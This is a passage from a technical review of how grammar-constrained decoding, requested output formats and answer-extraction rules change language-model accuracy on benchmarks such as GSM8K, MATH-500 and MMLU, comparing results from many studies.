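A similar mismatch may explain why a stricter answer type lowered accuracy in their experiments, while validity constraints helped in those of Nguyen and colleagues. Requiring an integer instead of a string lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points. The prompt printed in the paper specifies a string, so the grammar may have contradicted it. The paper also reports a drop of 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, but the starting score of 81.58% matches the 7B model's score in the main results. Starting from the 3B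 model's own 73.24%, the drop would be about 10 points.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the request for a format and only a minor part to the blocking.

### Why a model needs room to reason

A grammar can also do harm by leaving the model no room to work out the answer. The grammar in the egg example permits only a number, so the model must produce 91 immediately after the opening tag. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that, under a widely believed assumption about computational complexity, models cannot in general solve some problems without first writing out their working.

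Their example is deciding whether a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows, has a path from one given point to another. If the grammar permits only 0 or 1, the model must compute the answer in a single step. At each step, the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however large the graph is. Earlier work had shown that constant-depth circuits can simulate such a step, so any problem the model can solve in one step belongs to a class called TC⁰. The path problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, which theorists generally believe is not contained in TC⁰. If they are right, no model of this kind can solve the path problem in one step for graphs of every size.

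Writing intermediate tokens removes the limit, because the model runs through its layers again for each token. For any program that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, some model with a fixed number of layers can simulate it by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues show that the output can still follow a grammar if the grammar has one part for the reasoning and another for the answer.

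The proof covers only grammars with a finite set of outputs, and it doesn't establish how large a graph has to be before a particular model fails. The limit comes from how little the model can write rather than from the blocking of tokens, so a model that obeys a prompt asking for only 0 or 1 faces the same limit.

### Reasoning first, constraining afterwards

Several designs let a model reason freely and enforce the format only on the answer. They differ mainly in how the software decides when to start enforcing it.

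In CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues built on their proof, the model is prompted to put expressions between double angle brackets. The software enforces the grammar only inside the brackets, so the model can alternate between free reasoning and constrained expressions. On GSM-Symbolic, where models write a formula instead of a number, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% with either enforcement throughout or free reasoning, and 38% with CRANE. Formulas failed to parse 18% of the time with free reasoning and 6% with CRANE.

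Enforcing the format throughout generation can give better results than free reasoning. On FOLIO, a logic benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% with free reasoning, 39.4% with full enforcement and 46.3% with CRANE. The grammar let the model reason in comments, and enforcement raised the share of outputs that the logic software could run from 57% to 86%.

CRANE doesn't help if the model never opens the brackets. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (January 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues describe In-Writing, a method that lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforces a JSON answer. When they used both an opening brace and the end-of-sequence token as triggers, braces in the reasoning set off the enforcement too early, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30% compared with using the end-of-sequence token alone. With that token as the only trigger, the model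 finishes its response before the software makes it add a short JSON object, which takes 5 to 20 extra tokens.

On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% when it had to reason inside JSON and 77.9% with In-Writing. With the same reasoning as under In-Writing, its free responses scored only 66.2% when an extractor looked for the phrase "answer is:", so that gap of about 12 points came from the format of the answer. Using a larger model to extract the answer recovered most of the gap, raising the score to 74.7%.

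Reddy and colleagues separate the two stages completely. In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a model writes an unconstrained draft, and then the same model or another one writes the structured output with the draft in its prompt. The grammar stays the same, but the draft makes valid tokens more probable, so α rises and blocking invalid tokens distorts the output less. For the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, constrained decoding without a draft gave 27, the result of the first step, while the version with a draft gave the correct answer, 14. On MATH500, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average α from 0.80 to 0.92 and its strict accuracy from 43.6% to 52.8%.

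That is still well below the drafts' accuracy of 71.4%. When the draft was correct, Qwen2.5-7B's final output was correct only 75.7% of the time, so the second stage lost nearly a quarter of the correct answers when it should have just copied them. The other three models tested lost between 16% and 27% of their correct answers. The second stage also rewrites the solution steps as JSON, which gives it more opportunities to introduce errors. A second stage that copied only the answer might lose fewer, but the team didn't test one.

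### When enforcement is imperfect

All of this assumes that the software enforces exactly the grammar the developer intended. Geng and colleagues tested six enforcement programs, or engines, on schemas that developers really use, such as configuration files and descriptions of web services. Their benchmark has 9,558 of these. An engine can fail by rejecting a schema, by running out of time, or by accepting the schema and still producing invalid output. The test allowed 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and another 40 to generate one output per schema. These are the results for a group of medium-sized schemas from GitHub:

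| Engine | Schemas accepted | Valid output, all schemas | Valid output, accepted schemas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| Llamacpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

The open-source engines ran with the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI's engine accepted few schemas but handled most of those correctly. Outlines did worse than the model did with no engine, mainly because it timed out.

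Geng and colleagues also tested what each engine blocks, using an official test suite for JSON Schema, the language developers use to write these rules. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 of the 45 categories. Llamacpp and Outlines more often blocked valid outputs. Blocking valid outputs is worse for accuracy because it can prevent the model from writing the correct answer, which violates the main assumption in the proof by Nguyen and colleagues.

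An engine can also interfere with how a model splits text into tokens. A token may combine a quotation mark with the comma after it, and an engine that allows only one symbol at a time forces the model to use tokens it wouldn't normally produce. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly lower accuracy. Geng and colleagues suspect that Guidance did best of the engines on three reasoning tasks because of how it handles the mismatch. On GSM8K, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.1% without enforcement, between 81.6% and 83.7% with three other engines, and 83.8% with Guidance.

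These figures date from January 2025, and engines have since improved, at least on simpler schemas. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that its engine raised the share of Llama-3.1-70B's tool calls with valid arguments from 52% to 100%. Large schemas remain a problem. *ExtractBench* repeated its 210 extractions using the built-in enforcement of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that each provider supported only part of JSON Schema. No output for company financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields, was valid with or without enforcement.

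## Whether asking for a format lowers accuracy

Developers who require JSON usually also ask for it in the prompt, and that request can change a model's answers even if the software never blocks a token. Lee and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between free-form output and a required format the "format tax". Published estimates range from 0 to 36 points, and both extremes have been reported for the same model.

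### The dispute that began in 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers with answers formatted in three ways: by asking for the format in the prompt, by using the provider's JSON mode, and by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer. The study tested five models on GSM8K, on joining the last letters of names, on tracking objects that people swap, and on four classification tasks. It used nine versions of each prompt so that the results would not depend on one wording.

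On GSM8K, the losses depended on whether the prompt asked only for JSON or also gave a schema, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer:

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

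Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that parsing errors are not the main cause. That seems right for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON almost always parsed. But they also report that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K did not parse, and that its score rose by 44.8 points when they had a model repair the syntax. If the score before repair was the 23.4% in the table, the repair recovered about 70% of the loss. For Llama 3 8B, it recovered 14.5 of the 26 points lost.

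Field order caused some of the other accuracy losses. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning on the last-letter task, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. JSON mode often matched or beat free text on classification, where the answer comes from a fixed list and needs less reasoning.

The paper also says that stricter formats generally lower accuracy more, but its test of GPT-4o mini showed the opposite. OpenAI's schema enforcement, the strictest option, scored higher than both JSON mode and a plain request on all three reasoning tasks. It scored 2.9 points lower than free text on GSM8K, 1.1 lower on shuffled objects and 3.0 higher on last letters.

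*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024), a reply published by .txt, objects mainly that the prompts were not matched across conditions. The company makes constrained-decoding software, so it has a stake in the question. In the JSON-mode condition where Llama 3 8B did worst, the last-letter prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool, a schema or JSON. The model scored below 10%, compared with about 70% in free text. When Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the schema and a worked example, the same model scored 73% without the format enforced and 77% with it enforced.

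Leaving the schema out of the prompt can lower accuracy in newer models too. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, a developer's blog post, reports that Gemini scored 97.15% on a shuffled-objects task when it answered in free text, but 86.18% when the schema was only in the model's configuration.

Kurt's objection is fair, but his results don't rule out that asking for JSON lowers accuracy. Both last-letter scores come from a prompt that asks for JSON, so the four-point gain, about six of the 150 questions, measures the effect of enforcing the format rather than asking for it. His schema also required exactly four capital letters, a kind of constraint that helped by itself in matched-prompt experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. His free-text prompt scored about 66%, but it had different wording and a different example, the same flaw he had criticised.

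### Separating the request from the enforcement

Lee and colleagues varied asking for a format separately from enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. The formats were JSON, XML (a data format built from tags), Markdown and LaTeX, each with one part for the reasoning and another for the answer. The tasks were MATH-500, the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and the open-ended writing tasks of WritingBench. The prompts showed the format's grammar, worked examples or both.

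This table gives each model's average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks, and the change in points when the prompt asked for a format:

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Request only | Request and enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
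| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average when the prompt included both the grammar and examples, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. The team also tested 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format for statistical significance. Of these, 39 showed a significant effect, 36 from the request alone and 3 from enforcement alone. No format was consistently the worst. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the best format for extracting information from text depends on the model and dataset, with differences of 2 to 46 points on its accuracy measure.

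Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if its format was invalid, but a program that accepts only valid output couldn't use that answer. If validity and correctness were independent, about 32% of outputs would be both valid and correct without enforcement, and about 51% with it. Enforcement can therefore make many more correct answers usable without improving the reasoning.

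Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved on ZebraLogic, by up to 13.5 points. The team read 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors. A template with a reasoning field can apparently make a model work through a puzzle more carefully.

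Free-form output does not always show how well a model can do. On ZebraLogic, 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free-form responses were guesses with no reasoning. Excluding these guesses removes most of the model's gains from formatting on the puzzles, so the small loss in the table probably understates how much formatting lowers its accuracy.

Enforcing XML on GPT-5.4 nano produced the worst result, lowering its accuracy on MATH-500 by 59 points on average, while enforcing JSON did no harm. Under XML, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", and its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. The output was still valid XML, so a parser would accept it. With XML enforced and one prompt used for both models, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%.

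Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output in JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues shows that blocking invalid tokens can't turn a valid correct answer into a placeholder if nothing else changes. So either most of the model's correct answers were invalid XML before enforcement, or OpenAI's system changes something besides the permitted tokens.

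Asking for a format can also affect tasks that have no single correct answer. When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, a judge model rated its writing 13.7 points lower. With the LaTeX commands removed, the text still scored 10.1 points lower, so most of the drop did not come from the markup's appearance. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose freely, for example by naming a tree. Requests for a data format made their choices slightly more conventional on average, though only six models changed significantly when tested individually.

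### Shorter reasoning as a cause

Lee and colleagues argue that asking for a format leads a model to write less reasoning, which makes it answer fewer questions correctly. They compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and structured responses to the same questions. The structured response was shorter in 71% of the pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. The share of correct free-form answers that became wrong in the structured version was lowest where the two responses were about the same length, and above 40% where the structured response was much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly identical whether or not the format was enforced.

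This is suggestive, but the flip rate includes a lot of chance variation. Without enforcement, 24.1% of correct answers flipped, which would lower accuracy by about 15 points if nothing flipped the other way. The actual loss was about 4 points, so wrong answers that became right must have offset most of the flips. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, at which two runs of the same prompt often differ. Comparing pairs of free-form runs would show how much of the U-shaped pattern is unrelated to format. Compression also doesn't explain the flips in responses that got longer.

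There is better evidence that small rules about form shorten answers. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added rules such as "Do not use any commas" to ordinary requests for explanations and advice. The comma rule cut Llama-3.1-8B's average response from 685 tokens to 297. The team could partly predict a response's length from the model's internal activations before it wrote anything, so the shorter length seems to be set when the model processes the prompt. When the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to follow the rule, the rewritten answer recovered most of the lost length.

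The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to affect whether format rules lower accuracy. Base models showed no consistent loss under the same rules. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found a similar split with constrained decoding, which often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks.

However, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how comprehensive the answers were, not whether they were correct. On a separate benchmark that included maths, Llama's maths answers got no worse. Their results support the claim that format rules shorten what a model writes better than the claim that this shortening causes wrong answers.

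### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If accuracy drops because the model has to reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Tam and colleagues had already found that answering in free text and then converting the answer to the required format scored almost the same as free text alone, except for a few conversion errors by Llama 3 8B.

Lee and colleagues tested the six open-weight models with two calls instead of one. They asked only for an answer in the first call, then asked the model to put that answer into the format in the second. Using two calls raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Accuracy was significantly higher with two calls in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lower in 2.

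With two calls, several models scored higher than they had in free form. Qwen3-8B gained about 7 points on GPQA. Since reformatting alone can't make a wrong answer right, the second call must sometimes have finished or corrected the work, or given an answer the extractor could find after it had missed the first one.

Adding a second call can also lower accuracy. When the prompt described the LaTeX grammar but gave no examples, Qwen3-8B scored 31 points below free-form output on ZebraLogic with one call and 36 points below with two. Adding examples to the two-call prompt raised its score to about 3 points above free-form output. Reddy and colleagues found that the second stage can also lose answers that were already correct.

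The other remedy is to turn on thinking, so that the model reasons in its thinking block and then writes the formatted answer. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, and was significantly better in 43 of 72 comparisons but significantly worse in 11. Much of the gain is unrelated to format, because thinking also improves free-form answers. Qwen3-32B's free-form score on MATH-500 rose from 84.4% to 93.7% with thinking. It is more useful to compare formatted and free-form answers with thinking on for both. In that comparison, the average effect of a format ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8, depending on the model and task.

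Eight of the 11 significant losses were on ZebraLogic, where thinking lowered some models' scores even without a required format. Olmo 3 7B's free-form score, for example, fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with thinking on. The models had at most 8,192 tokens for thinking, so unfinished reasoning may explain some of these losses. If so, raising the limit would be a better fix than turning thinking off.

Without thinking, Qwen3-8B's writing was 13.7 points worse in LaTeX than in free form. With thinking on, it was still 11.9 points worse, while using two calls without thinking reduced the loss to 6.1 points.

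Some methods, such as In-Writing by Nguyen and colleagues, get a similar separation in a single call.

### How the schema changes the result

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a much larger loss of accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that lost none in Lee and colleagues' tests. On 100 hard competition maths problems, it scored 88.7% in free form and 52.5% in JSON.

The two results are compatible because the schemas were very different. Lee and colleagues asked for some reasoning and an answer. Fan's main schema takes 1,774 characters to describe. It asks for, among other things, a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, common mistakes to avoid, a check on every step and an alternative method. Haiku had 2,048 tokens for all of this and hit the limit on 49% of the problems. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the model scored 84.0%, only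 4.7 points below its free-form score.

Fan then gave four models the same problems with schemas of increasing size:

| Model | Free form | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Full schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
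| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With one reasoning field and one answer field, no model lost as much as a point of accuracy. GPT-4o did very badly when it could give only an answer, presumably because it had no room to work through the problem. The two Claude models still did well, but they may have written out their working despite the instruction. Fan's extractor would have accepted such output, since it takes the last number if it finds no JSON answer.

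The token limit doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's losses, because none of its answers hit the limit and quadrupling it raised the score only from 34% to 36%. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of requesting more information, Fan wrote a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. GPT-4o mini scored 62.3% with a simple prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% in JSON. About 9 points of the loss came from the extra demands and about 19 from giving the analysis in JSON.

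Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning compete for limited capacity, so accuracy falls when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-4o mini's outputs were longer in JSON, at 852 tokens compared with 752, so shorter output can't explain its lower accuracy. The reasoning may still have been shorter, because many of the fields were for other content.

The claim that strong models can handle a large schema without losing accuracy is less certain. When Fan later repeated the full-schema test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model, but it could also mean that Sonnet never handled the full schema reliably. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems, a net loss of seven problems that could easily be due to chance.

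Fan also tried having the models reason first and then write the JSON in the same response. This raised Haiku from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o mini from 37.4% to 56.7%. But the final JSON was much simpler than the full schema and close to the one with an approach, steps and an answer. Haiku scored 86.0% with that schema without reasoning before the JSON, so the simpler schema could explain all of its gain. GPT-4o mini scored only 47.1% with that schema, so reasoning first probably helped it as well.

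### Small models and answer-only formats

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. It compared enforced JSON with JSON requested in the prompt, rather than with free text, so the losses it measured come from enforcement. The enforced schema had room only for the answer.

Across three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, enforcing the format raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were both correct and valid barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, enforcement lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3% but raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 3.3% to 5.3%. A program that accepts only valid answers would have rejected most of the correct answers lost to enforcement.

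The change is still harmful because the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a program can't catch these by checking the format.

The restrictive schema probably explains much of the lost accuracy. In a smaller experiment with four models, accuracy was 26.8% when the answer-only schema was enforced, 31.5% when the prompt requested JSON, 36.5% when the enforced schema included a rationale field, and 40.7% when the models solved the problem before formatting the answer. The effect also varied by model, and SmolLM2, the largest of the three models in the main experiment, became more accurate with enforcement. Under Ray's definition, its tax is zero because the tax can't be negative.

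Ray's most striking result comes from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Both conditions used the same fields, so a lack of room to reason can't explain this drop. The outputs were also 100% valid without enforcement, so blocking only invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. Either the enforcement software also blocked some valid outputs, perhaps by requiring a particular field order or spacing, or the conditions differed in some other way. A developer using this setup would still have had the wrong meetings in the calendar, but the drop is better evidence of a problem with the setup than of JSON lowering accuracy in general.

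### A study that found almost no effect

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that the format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. They converted the same template into plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, each with a reasoning part and an answer part. They also varied the wording of the system prompt to separate the effects of the format from those of the instructions.

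The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of eight tasks and three formats, each tested at two significance levels. Format had a significant effect in 2 of the 24 at the 5% level and in 3 at the 10% level. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about 1.2 and 2.4 such results. The effects also went in both directions, with YAML raising accuracy on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7% and JSON lowering it on shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.

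This is good evidence that asking for a format doesn't greatly lower GPT-4o's accuracy on these tasks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. On three of the tasks, the model already scored at least 94% in plain text, which leaves little room to see a difference. On another task, which tests computer operations, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% in JSON, but the study counted this as no effect, so it would probably have missed a loss of the same size.

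The result also agrees with Fan's table, in which GPT-4o lost no accuracy with a reasoning field and an answer field. These studies conflict much less when their schemas are similar. With those two fields, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several other commercial models lose little or no accuracy, while the open-weight models tested by Lee and colleagues lose about four points.

Differences in training may explain what remains, but the developers of the commercial models haven't published enough to confirm this. The open-weight models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tested recent small models from five developers on logic problems, using a detailed schema in which each part begins with free-text reasoning. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was within 0.1 points on one benchmark and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

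### How much of the tax comes from scoring

Part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from the programs that score the answers. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with fixed rules and found an average loss of 10.1 points. When they replaced the rules with a language model that checked whether answers were mathematically equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points. About a third of the original loss had come from correct answers that the rules marked wrong, such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the reference was "3,5,7". The model changed the score from wrong to correct for 3.3% of free-form answers and 10.5% of Markdown answers, so the fixed rules had penalised Markdown much more than free-form text.

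Free-form answers can score lower because of how they are extracted. When Kurt rescored one set of Llama 3 8B's recorded free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as an extractor, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. Using the strict pattern for free text would have made JSON look much better by comparison.

The same problem may explain an unusually large benefit from formatting. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 59.8% on coding tasks with no required format and 88.6% when it had to use JSON. The paper suggests that the model reasons before it writes its visible answer, so a template helps it present the result. But the paper also calls the 59.8% anomalously low. A scorer that often failed to find the code in free-form replies would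 produce the same pattern.

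## How answer extraction changes benchmark scores

The choice of extractor can change a score far more than it did in Kurt's rescoring of Llama 3 8B's answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the same outputs from one model scored 0.3% under one rule and 80.0% under another. An extractor can miss an answer or pick the wrong one, and even a correctly extracted answer can fail to match the reference.

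### One reply, several answers

Suppose the egg problem is a multiple-choice question with the options A) 96, B) 91, C) 101 and D) 86, and a model gives this invented reply:

> If no eggs had broken, the answer is A, which is \boxed{96}.
>
> Five broke, so I choose (B), 91.
>
> Options C and D are impossible.

| Extractor | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Last box | 96 |
| Letter after "answer is" | A |
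| Last letter in brackets | B |
| Last single capital letter from A to D | D |
| Letter alone on the final line | Nothing |

A person can see that the model chose B, but only one of these extractions returns B. The last capital letter in this reply belongs to an option that the model rejected. In other replies, the last capital letter is often the answer, because models usually reach their conclusion near the end.

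*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which extractors got different results from the same Qwen3-32B reply. The reply ended with "the correct answer is", followed by the text of an option inside LaTeX commands. One extractor found nothing. Another missed the final sentence because of the LaTeX and returned an answer from the thinking block. A third returned the option's text where the benchmark expected a letter, and a fourth returned the C from a unit of measurement. Only a search for a letter in brackets found the model's final choice.

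On multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of having it write a reply. But this doesn't measure the same thing as scoring written replies. On one benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% using probabilities and 45.7% when it wrote replies, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% using probabilities and 85.9% when it wrote replies. Comparing probabilities also leaves no room for reasoning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and found that average accuracy was 39.9% using probabilities and 62.0% when the models could reason before answering.

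### Five models under five rules

Jo and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per output. Two of their five extraction rules came from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation program, and two were improved versions of these. The fifth matched a format that the Qwen team recommends and needed an extra instruction in the prompt, so its scores reflect a different prompt as well as a different extractor.

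On MMLU, the ranking of the three Qwen3 models depended on the rule used to extract answers. With a strict search for phrases such as "answer is", the 8B model came first, then the 32B and the 14B. With a wider set of phrases, the order was 14B, 32B, 8B. With a search for letters in brackets, it was 8B, 14B, 32B.

The differences were even larger on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
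| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness, strict rule | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Harness, flexible rule | 33.3% | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Wider set of phrases | 89.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Recommended format | 93.5% | 88.6% | 54.8% | 85.8% |
| Asking the model again | 95.0% | 91.1% | 76.0% | 91.1% |

Under the flexible rule, R1-Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-32B by 52 points. With the recommended format, it loses by 8.

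Unfinished reasoning also made answers harder to extract. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU outputs had no closing think tag, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. The team examined how each model's best extraction rule handled these outputs. Rules that look for phrases found an answer in 45% to 69% of them, while rules that look for letters found one in more than 92%. But many of those letters were probably not answers. The letters extracted from R1-Llama-8B's outputs were right 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The answers that the phrase rules found were right 54% to 60% of the time. These figures come from different models, but they show why a higher extraction rate doesn't always mean a better extractor.

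Extraction may also explain some failed attempts to reproduce published scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the public score for Qwen3-32B was 79.8%. Jo and colleagues scored their own outputs at 63.0% with the publisher's extraction rules and 72.1% with the harness's rule. Their prompts were also less specific than the publisher's, so extraction may not account for the whole gap.

### Asking the model for its answer again

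Jo and colleagues propose a second call to the model as a remedy. The software gives the model the original question and its own full output, adds the word "Answer:", and runs it with thinking off. For multiple-choice questions, the software then compares the probabilities of the options. For other questions, the model writes a short answer that is easy to extract.

On MMLU, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points compared with each model's best extraction rule. Qwen3-32B gained the most, going from 82.1% to 87.1%, so that larger Qwen3 models now scored higher than smaller ones. The team takes this order as a sign that the new scores are more accurate. Larger models would be expected to score higher, but a method that happened to favour them would produce the same order.

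The second call may produce a new answer instead of extracting the one already given, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ. They also had other models make the second call, which partly tests this. The same outputs from R1-Llama-8B scored 67.5% when Gemma-3-1B extracted the answers, 68.8% when R1-Llama-8B did, and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. The scores would have been equal if every model had copied the stated answer. Qwen3-8B may be better at finding the answer, but it may also have corrected some mistakes.

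When two models with only 1 billion parameters extracted the final answers from Qwen3-32B's outputs, the scores were 86.5% and 86.9%, almost the same as the 87.1% when Qwen3-32B extracted them itself. Models that small could not come near those scores by answering the questions themselves, so they must mostly have been extracting Qwen3-32B's answers.

New answers are most likely where the reasoning is unfinished, since the output may contain no answer to read. For Qwen3-32B, 2.8% of outputs had unfinished reasoning, and the best extraction rule already got 37% of those right. New answers there could add at most 1.8 points, so at least 3.2 of the 5.0 points gained came from outputs with finished reasoning. For the other four models, unfinished outputs could account for the whole gain.

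Whether this is a problem depends on what the benchmark is for. A developer whose product makes the same second call would want the score to include its effect. If the score should describe only the original output, a weak model is safer than a strong one for extracting the answer, because it is less able to fix mistakes. Jo and colleagues instead recommend using the same model for both calls, because they consider giving a final answer part of what the benchmark tests. In either case, it would help to know how often the second answer contradicts a clearly stated first answer.

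### Finding an answer and matching it

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated parsing failures, where the extractor finds nothing, from matching errors, where it finds an answer but the comparison with the reference gives the wrong verdict. They asked models to end with "Final answer:" and then the answer. To determine which replies were really correct, they used a large language model, whose labels agreed with people's on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. The table shows how many points fixed patterns added to or took from some models' accuracy:

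| Model | Task | Total | Parsing | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 70B | Open-form maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Finding answers in a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the required phrase, so the extractor had something to return. But the pattern captures everything after "Final answer:", and the verifier accepts only the correct letter alone. A reply ending in "Final answer: B) 91" would count as wrong even if B was correct. The model probably wrote something like this, although other wording would have the same effect. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places among the 36 models, while the much smaller Qwen-3 4B rose by three or four.

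Matching errors do not show up in the extraction rate. They lower accuracy among the extracted answers, so they look like a lack of knowledge. On MMLU, only 0.1% of Qwen-3 32B's outputs were unparsable, yet its score fell by 27.9 points.

For questions about a passage, the team scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. A correct answer in a full sentence scores lower because of its extra words. The choice of measure, rather than anything unusual in the replies, therefore explains some of the 28.7 points that Gemma-3 27B lost. In maths, the verifier also has to recognise different ways of writing the same quantity.

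### Patterns, large judges and small ones

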